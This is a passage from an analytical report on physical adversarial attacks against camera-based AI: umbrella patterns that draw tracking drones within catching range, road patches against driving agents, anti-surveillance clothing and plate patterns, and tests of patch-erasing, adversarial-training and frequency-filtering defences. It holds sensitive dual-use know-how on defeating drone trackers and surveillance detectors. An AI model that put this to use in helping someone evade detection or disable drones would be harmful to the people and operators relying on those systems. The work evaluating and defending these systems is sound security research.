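The user of such a drone marks a person on the screen. A neural network called a tracker then finds that person in each new frame and draws a box around them. The drone usually estimates distance from the size of the box. An object *s* metres tall at distance *d* appears *p* = *fs*/*d* pixels tall, where *f* depends on the camera. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size.

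To attack the drone, the person points the umbrella at it and hides behind the pattern. The tracker draws its box around a small part of the umbrella, and the drone flies forward as if the person had moved away. Its final distance is

*d* = α*r**d*₀

where *d*₀ is the starting distance, *r* is the size of the false box relative to the umbrella, and α is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. If the umbrella appears as large as the person and the box covers half of it, a drone that starts 12 metres away will stop at 6 metres.

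A pattern with a single decoy has no further effect at that point, so Xie and colleagues designed a progressive pattern with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. As the drone approaches, the camera records finer detail and the tracker can move to a smaller shape. If each move halves the box, the drone goes from 12 metres to 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and then less than 0.4.

Errors build up because each wrong box moves the drone, and the next frame starts from the new position. A correct box would make the person look too large, so the drone would back away and reverse the effect. But the umbrella covers much of the person, so the tracker has little chance to recover. The researchers found that crouching behind the umbrella made the attack more successful. A drone that relies only on box size has no record of the person's true distance, unlike a car with spatial memorisation, which keeps a correct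 detection after the sign disappears.

#### Tests on a research drone

Xie and colleagues first tested umbrellas on a drone they had built themselves, using trackers whose internals they knew. For safety, somebody carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the tracker's box regained its original size. The progressive patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, for both trackers they were made for, while the ordinary patterns never did.

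The study's 100% success rate comes from these carried trials, so it doesn't reflect the effects of real flight. The 100% rates for bringing the drone within 9 metres are even less informative, because starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began within that limit.

#### Tests on commercial drones

The team then made ten flights with each of three commercial drones, without access to their software:

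| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

A person can catch a drone with a net gun from 9 metres, project false images into its cameras from 6 metres, and hit it with the umbrella from half a metre. The researchers demonstrated a net capture and a crash. With only ten flights per drone, the difference between 60% and 80% could easily be chance.

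In one flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen confirmed the mechanism by showing that the tracking box had shrunk onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone was moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, computed for a tracker called MixFormer, was ordinary rather than progressive and looked roughly like a standing person. The others failed, which suggests that opening a patterned umbrella isn't enough. A simple picture of a person might also have worked, but the main flight results don't include one for comparison.

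The digital tests give some idea of how a picture would do. The score is how often the box shrank enough, averaged over several limits. A photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0%, about the same as the ordinary patterns at 33.9%, while the progressive patterns scored 53.6%. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph scored 12.6% and the progressive patterns 34.0%. A computed pattern is therefore more useful to someone who doesn't know in advance who will hold the umbrella or where.

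Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on its tracking state. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, points out that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing to check the camera against.

#### The manufacturers' responses

The researchers told DJI and HoverAir about the problem before publishing, but the study doesn't report a reply from either. DroneXL asked DJI for comment and had received none when it published its article. DroneXL argues that the fault lies in how visual tracking works, so an ordinary software patch may not fix it.

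In June 2026 DJI announced that the security firm OnDefend had found no critical, high or medium risks in two of its other drones, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E. The announcement describes tests of software, hardware and radio links. A drone could pass all of these tests and still follow a false box, because the person with the umbrella doesn't need to break into the drone.

Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, quotes Xie as arguing that people should reconsider using autonomous drones in public, security and police work. The flights give some reason for concern, but all three drones were consumer models. A police drone with a different tracker or extra distance sensors might respond differently.

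### Closed-loop driving tests

In a closed-loop test, the machine's actions affect what its camera records next, so researchers can measure crashes and other consequences directly. The drone flights were tests of this kind. Trying to make a real car crash is dangerous, so researchers mostly run closed-loop car tests in simulators.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving programs from a public competition, in the driving simulator CARLA. They assumed that the attacker knew the recognition model but not the rest of the program. They computed patches for the road surface and measured whether the car finished its route or left its lane.

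Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. TCP drove normally past a patch of random noise and past a computed patch that hadn't been adjusted for the simulator's lighting. It stopped only for the adjusted patch, and three repeats gave the same result.

Patches designed to steer the car off course failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the model's output. Both programs compare the model's direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route, and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. Their controllers, which turn the proposed path into steering commands, can also reduce the effect of an error. Wong and colleagues then bypassed the model and fed the programs a constant left turn, an error at least as severe as any a patch could cause, and the car still stayed in its lane.

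When the researchers switched off the GPS rules, their patch made TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still took the turn correctly. They calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rules gave no such protection against the stopping patches, presumably because a car that stops on its route still points the right way.

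The tests covered one straight road and one turn, and the three programs date from 2021 and 2022. The researchers also switched off realistic lighting on the patches, which would have bleached their colours. A printed patch would probably work less well on a real road.

Steering attacks have worked on other systems. *PCLA* (2025) describes an earlier CARLA study in which a printed patch beside the road made the car steer towards it and crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites patches on the road surface that made cars with automated lane-centring leave their lane before a driver could react. A system that keeps a car between the lane markings may have no planned route to compare with the camera's output. An attack's success therefore depends heavily on whether the car has independent information about where it should go.

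#### Newer planners and collisions

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on newer driving planners, which generate a path for the car from its sensor data. It used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded drives. The test isn't fully closed-loop, because a planner's mistake doesn't change the images it receives next.

On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A patch with a random texture left the rates unchanged. All these percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 scenes, in which case the designed patch caused two extra collisions for each planner. Across all the drives tested, one of the two planners that reached 33.3% was much less affected, with a collision rate of no more than 3.7%.

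The random patch also shows that an attack success rate can be misleading. By the study's measure, the patch succeeded 100% of the time against one planner, but it caused no additional collisions.

Other studies look at attacks that last longer or involve several people. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts patterned T-shirts on groups of simulated pedestrians and tests the detector alone, then the car's steering and braking. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies an attacking vehicle that tries to divert a self-driving car onto another route. The attacker has to keep influencing the car through many rounds of detection, planning and movement. The researchers also tried this with a small model car.

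### What manufacturers don't disclose

Wang and colleagues don't know which detectors their four cars used, how many frames each needed to accept a sign, or why two patches hid the stop sign from Car 2 but none hid the speed limit sign from it. The manuals and websites for most brands mention only a camera for reading signs, but they don't rule out other sources of information.

Because the vulnerable car is anonymous, owners of the five possible models can't tell whether theirs was the one affected, and other researchers can't check whether a software update has fixed it. The commercial drones' trackers are also undisclosed, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the successful umbrella exploited a weakness they share with MixFormer or just looked enough like a person.

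The car trials were also limited to what the dashboard displayed. They didn't test whether a car would brake for a false stop sign or speed up after a false limit, or how a driver would respond to the display. They were daytime tests at 5 mph, and a car at normal road speed has less time to detect a sign.

The results are an even poorer guide to slow-moving delivery robots or to robotaxis, which usually combine cameras with lidar and detailed maps. To estimate the risk for either, researchers would need to test the complete product or learn from its manufacturer what it does when its sensors give conflicting readings.

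## Reports from public use of disguises and anti-surveillance patterns

People outside laboratories have also tried to hide from working cameras, usually without knowing which software processes the images. Their reports can show that a disguise worked at least once, but seldom how often it works, because hardly anyone counts the failures.

### Marines, a cardboard box and a fir tree

In the best-known report, Marines hid from a camera in a cardboard box rather than using a computed pattern. Paul Scharre, a US Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He heard it from Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose Squad X programme was developing systems to warn infantry squads of threats. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days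 walking around in front of one of these systems, a robot, to supply training data. On the seventh day, they would win a game if any of them could touch the robot undetected. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle.

The robot detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

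Squad X used several kinds of sensor. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes a week of tests with Marines in California, in which autonomous air and ground vehicles detected threats. The vehicles in a later experiment had ground radar and camera-based sensing, according to Army Technology. It isn't clear which sensors or detector the robot used in the game, but Root's explanation that a walking person looks different from a standing one suggests that it relied on pictures. The programme was also meant to find weaknesses. A project member quoted by DARPA (2019) valued the experiments partly because they let Marines learn what the technology couldn't do.

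A detector learns whichever clues separate people from the background in its training pictures. If everyone in those pictures is walking, the clues might include a tall, narrow outline and a head above a pair of shoulders. A somersaulting Marine is in full view but shows few of them. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift, which occurs when a system has to interpret data unlike its training data.

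The box and the tree also covered the Marines. A detector that finds no person in a picture of a cardboard box has arguably classified the visible pixels correctly. The box's movement is suspicious, but a detector that processes each frame separately can't use that clue. An operator could add an alarm for anything that moves, but dogs and blowing litter would set it off too. Extra training pictures of people rolling and crawling would probably help with the somersaults, but would help much less with somebody completely hidden in a box.

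Eight misses in eight approaches leave the robot's true detection rate uncertain. If the approaches were independent, a robot that detected disguised Marines 31% of the time would still miss all eight in about one game in 20. Two pairs moved together, so the uncertainty is larger. The story also lacks a control, such as a Marine who walked up to the robot normally that day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even poorer guide to the detectors of 2026.

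### CV Dazzle and older face detectors

In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey introduced CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up designs meant to prevent software from finding a face. They targeted Viola–Jones cascades, the standard face detectors of the time, and hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026) lists the same target in a comparison of disguises. These detectors slide a window across the picture and compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The band across the eyes, for example, is usually darker than the cheeks below it. The software runs such comparisons in stages and discards the window at the first stage it fails.

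In a simplified example, one stage requires the cheeks to be at least 20 units brighter than the eyes, on a scale from 0 to 255. A bare face with cheeks at 140 and eyes at 90 passes easily. Dark paint that lowers the cheeks' average to 100 leaves a difference of 10, so the software rejects the window and never examines the rest of the face. Hair across the bridge of the nose can disrupt other comparisons in the same way.

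The designs became less effective when neural networks replaced the cascades. A network doesn't reject a face because of one failed brightness test, and engineers can train it on faces that are turned, badly lit or partly covered. Painting a cheek hides some facial features but usually leaves enough visible for the network to detect the face. Some protesters have worn the make-up anyway, although it makes them easy for people to spot.

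Harvey named the designs after the zigzag "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War. An assessment quoted in Works That Work's *The Art and Science of Military Camouflage* found that the statistics didn't prove the paint was a disadvantage. It suggested continuing to use it because it cost little and raised the crews' morale.

### Detecting a person and recognising a face

CV Dazzle attacked face detection, while most of the patterned clothes of 2026 target person detection. Sellers and journalists often describe both as defeating face recognition, which involves more than detection. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) divides recognition into four steps: the software finds a face, locates the eyes, nose and mouth to line it up, converts its features into a "faceprint", and compares the faceprint with stored ones.

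A person detector draws a box around a body without identifying anyone, so a shirt that suppresses the box leaves the wearer's face in the picture for other software to match. The shirt would protect the wearer's identity only if the system looked for faces solely inside the detector's boxes. A mask can prevent a face match while the person detector still counts the wearer.

The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* opens by claiming that the right garment can make someone invisible to face recognition software. The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* describes knitwear from the Italian company Cap_able in similar terms, although the company's founder, Rachele Didero, talks more generally about patterns that confuse an algorithm.

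Petrelli and colleagues collected 120 ideas from designers for disguises against face recognition and tested 50 of them in the laboratory, where 19 worked. They then made seven disguises that needed no knowledge of computing, and 14 people wore them through a corridor, a hall and an access gate. The software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so it might have failed to recognise people there even without disguises. The researchers therefore used only the gate for a larger trial with 39 people.

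Petrelli and colleagues also found that the software improved between 2021 and 2024. Police tests in Britain also suggest improvement, though the figures they cite aren't directly comparable. In a 2018 trial, 8 of the system's 42 matches were correct, which measures how far the police could trust a match. In a 2022 study on London streets, the software correctly identified 89% of a group of known participants, which measures how likely it was to recognise somebody it was looking for.

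Some products interfere with one sensor but not others. *404 Media* tested Zenni's ID Guard lenses, which reflect infrared light, and found that the wearer couldn't unlock an iPhone with Face ID. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* (2026) notes that an ordinary camera in daylight still gets an identifiable picture.

### Simon Weckert's shirt

In 2026 the German artist Simon Weckert released a shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes. He made it in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin, where software is meant to pick out suspicious behaviour. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of a camera connected to a YOLO detector, which drew a box labelled "person" around him. The box disappeared whenever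 he held up the shirt and returned when he took it away.

The repetition makes a chance miss unlikely. But Koebler was holding the shirt, so it was flatter than it would be on a moving body and covered much of him. The article doesn't mention a plain shirt held in the same position, so readers can't separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering him.

Other evidence also suggests that the pattern itself contributes. Weckert (2026) says in *Digital Camouflage* that the pattern was trained with the open-source system of Hu and colleagues, whose own T-shirt hid its wearers from YOLOv2 in about 77% of frames. A writer for Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* also reproduced the effect with a detector that runs in a web browser, which boxed distant passers-by but not the man in the shirt. The writer seems to have tested Weckert's own pictures, in which case the test confirms the result for another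 detector but not for another place or wearer.

Weckert's claims about the shirt are more cautious than those in some of the coverage, such as Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, which states that AI video systems can't detect it. Weckert says that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that the shirt doesn't guarantee anonymity. He told Koebler that he couldn't claim it works on the Berlin cameras because their software is secret. He expects to need a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

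### Bill Swearingen's patterns

Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, has published more about his test conditions. He presented his project, noRecognition, at the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON in August 2026. His program generates patterns by trial and error, and he told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he had run 31.7 million digital tests. Green's *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026) mentions some unsuccessful attempts, including shirts printed with text and shirts printed with dozens of faces.

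Swearingen tests each pattern on 11 models, which hamradio.my lists as five person detectors, four face detectors and two programs that match faces. Most are publicly available, although some articles describe the models as the software behind products such as Axon's body cameras. Only one comes from a deployed surveillance camera, and Swearingen extracted it from the equipment of Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates across the United States.

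On the Flock detector, patterns covering the whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. The best rates were 90% on a common YOLO detector and 86% on face detection. Nearly all these figures come from simulations of the print and the camera, and Swearingen has left systematic tests with real cloth and lenses for later. At the 61.7% rate, a pattern would hide someone in all of five independent pictures only about 9% of the time.

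Swearingen's tests have two useful controls. He scores the patterns on pictures of people that the program didn't use to design them, and he compares each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size. The 61.7% appears to be the total before he subtracts the black panel's result, so the pattern's own contribution is probably smaller. The black panel matters especially for face detection, because one of the products is a neck gaiter, which hides half the face whatever is printed on it.

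Swearingen says he has beaten each of the 11 models he has tested, but no single pattern beats them all. Someone who doesn't know which detector a camera uses therefore can't be sure which pattern to choose.

In the main physical demonstration, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a test pattern and drove it past a working Flock camera. He reported that the pattern worked, though the wheels caused problems. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech article on the test, notes that it involved one camera, that it has not been independently audited, and that neither the raw logs nor the full video has been released. The test is evidence that a pattern can work on a real camera, but one test is too few to usefully estimate how often.

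### Clothes on sale

Demand for these products doesn't depend much on evidence that they work. By 4 September 2026, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for noRecognition's clothes, according to Green. Swearingen had asked for $5,000. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers five other clothing sellers, including Cap_able and Yelo Pomelo, as well as Reflectacles, whose glasses block or reflect infrared light. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming* criticizes most brands for publishing no test results.

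A similar wave came in 2019, after the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues spread on social media. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* suggests the patch's popularity probably encouraged people to create T-shirts meant to evade AI. Buyers had little reason to expect the same result from a shirt, because the researchers had tested a stiff board held in a particular position.

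The security writer Bruce Schneier worries about people who rely on such products. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he calls them mostly "security theater" and adds that even a tested garment may fail against the next version of the software. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) had earlier reported that campaigners approached several of the researchers involved about using adversarial patterns in dangerous situations. It also found that physical testing in the field was minimal and that papers gave few details about the people who took part.

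Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies can't train their models on them, and he sells limited runs in which each garment has its own pattern. This should keep the patterns effective for longer. But a unique pattern could also make the wearer easier to follow, because anyone who notices the garment in one recording can search for it in others.

### Number plates and the law

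Drivers have tried similar methods on number plates. Videos that circulated in 2025 showed printed patterns that left a plate readable to people but hindered plate-reading software. The videos don't show how often roadside cameras would fail to read such plates. Those cameras may use different software and take several pictures of each car.

Florida had already tightened its law. The governor approved the change on 19 May 2025 (Florida Senate, 2025), and it took effect on 1 October. *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (Florida House of Representatives, 2025) bans putting a coating, covering or other material on or around a plate if it interferes with the plate's legibility or "the ability to record any feature or detail". A pattern can therefore break the law even if a police officer can easily read the number.

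Obscuring a plate used to be a non-criminal traffic offence. The law now sets these penalties:

| Conduct | Offence | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly altering or obscuring a plate | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Making or selling an obscuring device | First-degree misdemeanour | 1 year |
| Using an obscuring device to help commit a crime or escape arrest | Third-degree felony | 5 years |

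The law defines an obscuring device as a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device" for hiding, switching or obscuring plates, or for interfering with recording. A printed sticker may not count as a device in this sense, but the general ban on coverings would apply to it anyway. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) argues that the real aim is to protect the state's network of plate readers. Officials say the law is about safety and hit-and-run drivers. The law also alarmed people who weren't trying to avoid cameras, and City of Weston's *Florida's New License Plate Law* (2025) reassured drivers that it doesn't ban all plate frames.

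Centrum.cz reports that Czech law doesn't directly ban a patterned wrap like the one on the Toyota, but the owner has to register a change of colour within ten days and keep the plate readable.

Hiding a car's plate number may not stop Flock's system from identifying the car, because the system also records make, colour, type and distinctive details such as damage. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) discusses how the company's cameras can use decals and roof racks to follow a car without a readable plate. A car with an unusual pattern would be especially easy to find again if the software did detect it. Sprays and plate covers also tend to attract police attention, according to Gizmodo.

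### Military decoys

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage against human observers, but there is little public evidence that they have used computed patterns in combat. Something close to this appeared in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, when satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to identify an aircraft. The tyres would work much as the Marines' disguises did, by changing the outline that the software has learned to recognise. Neither the pictures nor Moore's remark shows whether the tyres ever caused a missile or drone to miss.

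RAND, an American research institute, examined whether adversarial attacks are practical in war. An enemy probably can't add noise directly to the images from a remote sensor, so many of the attacks in the early research wouldn't be possible. RAND also expects that combining different kinds of sensor would reduce the risk. Tyres that disrupt a visible-light image of a bomber, for example, may affect its radar image much less.

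### Which attempts become public

People like to post videos of disguises that work, and they usually don't report the ones that fail. Suppose 100 people each film a short clip of themselves in a shirt that has no effect on the detector, which misses a person in 5% of such clips anyway. About five of them will have a convincing video to post, and viewers who never learn about the other attempts may conclude that the shirt works.

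Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap* is a rare account of failures. A researcher at the American technology company used a program to place small squares of coloured tape on pictures of a person until a detector no longer detected the person. The researcher then stuck about 70 real squares onto an outfit, but the attack failed because the tape curved around the body and fell into shadow, which the simulation had not included. Larger pieces of cardboard and face masks covered in tape also failed because they did not stay facing the camera. The research paper that followed left out both attempts and described only a later method.

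Successes can also be underreported, because someone who has used a disguise to avoid the police has good reason not to publish it. Many wearers don't know whether their disguises worked. Surveillance cameras don't show people whether they have been detected, so wearers can't tell when a software update has made their clothes useless.

Most videos also leave out the human observer. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* notes that Weckert stands out to the eye in his demonstration. A shirt that stops software from drawing a box around its wearer may still make that person the first one noticed by a guard watching the same video.

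## Tests of the defences

Operators can change their software to help their cameras detect people in patterned clothes. Researchers' defences of this kind often do well in their first tests but much worse against an attacker who takes them into account. The size of the pattern also matters. Most of these defences date from when the usual threat was a square of cardboard, which covers far less of a person than a whole outfit does.

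### Finding the patch and erasing it

The most obvious defence is to remove the patch before the detector processes the picture. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and suppresses the areas where it changes most. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a neural network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, completes the shape and deletes it. NAPGuard uses an object detector trained to draw boxes around patches.

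Jedi measures entropy, which is how varied the pixels in a small window are. If 16 pixels all have the same brightness, the entropy is 0 bits, and if all 16 differ, it is 4 bits. Jedi maps the windows with high entropy, uses a small network to complete the outline and fills in the area. An ordinary QR code would probably trigger LGS because it is full of hard edges. It might not trigger Jedi, because pixels that are all either black or white have an entropy of at most 1 bit.

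*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on Faster R-CNN against attackers with full access to the detector and the defence. The table gives the average precision in detecting people.

| Defence | No attack | Cardboard patch | Repeating texture on clothes | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
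| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The patch is the design by Thys and colleagues, pasted onto photographs. The texture by Hu and colleagues and the AdvCaT camouflage were both worn by rendered figures. When these figures wore no attack pattern, the undefended detector found them with a precision of 86.4%. SAC and Jedi restored much of the performance lost to the patch, but none of the four defences helped much against the texture or the camouflage.

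Erasing can also do harm when nobody is attacking. In their study of one outfit against many defences, Zhang and colleagues rendered people in clothes with a random texture. Faster R-CNN scored 88.5% on them without a defence and 48.5% with SAC, presumably because SAC deleted the harmless clothing and much of the person. A camera with this defence might miss somebody in a boldly patterned shirt.

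### Why clothes defeat defences built for patches

Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) caps the detector's internal values, because patches tend to produce unusually large ones. It doesn't alter the picture. Its settings don't depend on the size of the patch, so Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether patch size matters. They pasted square patches onto photographs of people, starting with a side 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a box 60 by 170 centimetres, that patch would be 36 centimetres wide and cover about 13% of the box.

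At this size, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 37.3% without a defence and at least 53% with FNC, even when the attacker had designed the patch to get past FNC. The researchers then gradually enlarged the patch until its side was 1.5 times as long, or 54 centimetres in this example. Patches designed without FNC in mind still left precision above 60%. Patches designed against FNC lowered precision quickly as they grew, and at the largest size FNC gave no significant benefit. Every patch had the same 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, so the attack gained from covering more of the person, not from a more detailed pattern.

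The invented detector from earlier, which adds up 0.08 units of evidence from each of 100 cells and needs a total above 5, shows why area matters. Suppose a defence limits each cell's evidence to between −0.1 and 0.1. A patch over five cells can then subtract at most 0.5 from the 7.6 that the other cells supply, so the detector still finds the person. A shirt and trousers over 60 cells can subtract 6 from the remaining 3.2, so the detector misses the person. Erasing the clothes wouldn't help, because 3.2 is already below 5. SAC's result with harmless clothes suggests that real detectors have the same problem, though less severely.

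#### Nine defences and one outfit

Zhang and colleagues also tested nine defences in the trial of worn clothes described earlier, filmed from 4 metres. These were the five defences above and four more. Adversarial training trains the detector on attacked pictures, IDBD looks for areas with high entropy and sharp changes in brightness, APE finds and clips unusual internal values, and UDF adds a computed border to the picture.

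One set of clothes had a pattern computed only on the undefended Faster R-CNN. For another, the researchers computed the pattern on three versions together: the undefended detector, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. The other seven defences played no part in the design. These are the shares of frames in which each outfit hid its wearer:

| Defence | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three versions |
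|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Adversarial training looks almost completely effective in the first column but fails in most frames in the second. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence for every set of clothes in the study, so they probably never detected the clothes as a patch.

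Results in rendered pictures did not reliably predict these results. In renderings, the pattern computed on the undefended detector cut precision with LGS and IDBD to below 2%, but the real clothes hid people from detectors with these defences in only about a quarter of frames. In renderings of the three-version pattern, Jedi did best of the nine, with a precision of 17.2%, but it came fifth with the real clothes.

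All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per test and a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points around the 64.8%. The outfit worked more than 80% of the time against every defence when seen from the front at 4 metres, but most defences did better when the wearer was side-on. Averaged over all angles, its success against most defences fell with distance but always stayed above 20%. The clothes therefore beat the defences most of the time, under fairly favourable conditions and by the generous definition of success described earlier.

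### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the network while it is learning. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of *L*( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

where *x* is a picture, *y* the correct boxes, δ the attacker's change and *L* the detector's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change that the rules allow, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes.

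The usual rule lets δ change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount, such as 4 steps on a scale of 255. Nobody could print such a change on a shirt. But in tests by Li and colleagues, a detector trained on such changes kept a precision of 30.5% against the repeating texture and 39.6% against the camouflage, far more than any of the defences designed for patches.

Their own method, PBCAT, adds visible patches to the training. For each object in a training picture, the program has a 50% chance of picking a random square inside the object's box. The position varies so that the network can't learn to use the patch to locate the box. The program divides the square into 64 smaller ones, calculates how strongly each affects the detector's error and keeps the more influential half. It may change the colours there by up to 64 steps, and it adds faint noise of up to 4 steps over the whole picture.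 It uses one backward pass through the network to update both the attack and the weights, which limits the training time. Training Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 44 hours, compared with 34 for training with faint noise alone.

Each detector below faced attackers with full access to it:

| Detector and training | Cardboard patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
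| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

Faster R-CNN's precision on photographs without an attack fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. The gains are large but uneven, and at a precision of 16.8%, DN-DETR would miss most wearers of the textured clothes. The researchers didn't test YOLO detectors because the method starts from an adversarially trained network, and nobody had released a suitable one for YOLO.

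The faint noise was essential to the training. Faster R-CNN trained only with patches scored 1.6% against the texture and 0.8% against the camouflage, so training on patches gave little protection against patterned clothes. Using larger patches didn't solve this. In one comparison, doubling their width lowered the score against the texture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches cover too much of the object for the network to learn from it.

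The researchers' physical test was limited to four videos of people in two older kinds of adversarial clothing. They report that the detector found the people in most frames, but they give no rate. Neither kind of clothing had been designed to defeat PBCAT. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing weakens an attack. Printing usually does, but the change in Jedi's ranking shows that someone relying on digital tests can still pick the wrong defence.

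### Filtering by frequency

Adversarial patterns tend to have stronger contrast than ordinary surfaces, in coarse shapes as well as fine detail. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (April 2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues built a filter that uses this difference.

The program turns the picture grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block has brightnesses *a* and *b* and the bottom row *c* and *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

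- ½(*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*), the difference between right and left
- ½(*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*), the difference between bottom and top
- ½(*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*), the difference between the diagonals

The program squares the three results, adds them and takes the square root. Plain cloth gives 0. A block that straddles the edge between a black and a white QR module, with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, gives 1. The program then averages each block's value with those of the neighbouring blocks and marks any average above 0.17 as suspicious.

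To find coarser patterns, the program replaces each block with the single value ½(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) and repeats the process on the smaller picture. These values are about twice as large, so the threshold doubles. The program then blurs the suspicious areas and runs the detector. Coarse filtering can blur away a small, distant person, so the program tries zero, one, two and three rounds and combines the boxes from all four versions. A QR code on a shirt would probably become a grey smudge, which shouldn't interfere with pedestrian detection.

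#### Attacks designed around the filter

The researchers tried three attacks with full knowledge of the defence. One computed the patch against the filter and the detector together. Another added a penalty for contrast. The third kept the patch's colour values within a band 0.17 wide so that the filter wouldn't mark it.

The third attack did the most damage to an ordinary Faster R-CNN behind the filter, cutting its precision to 58.8%. The researchers therefore combined the filter with a detector adversarially trained with faint noise. The contrast penalty was the most damaging attack on this combination, but it lowered the precision only to 88.0%.

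They support this combination with a proof that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the measured contrast in round *i* can't exceed 2^*i* × ε. They conclude that a pattern with low contrast must be a small change to the picture, which adversarial training can handle. But this is the converse of what they proved, and it doesn't follow. Dyeing a white shirt evenly black changes every pixel of the shirt by a large amount and creates no contrast inside it. The attack with the contrast penalty partly tests whether an attacker could exploit such broad, smooth shading.

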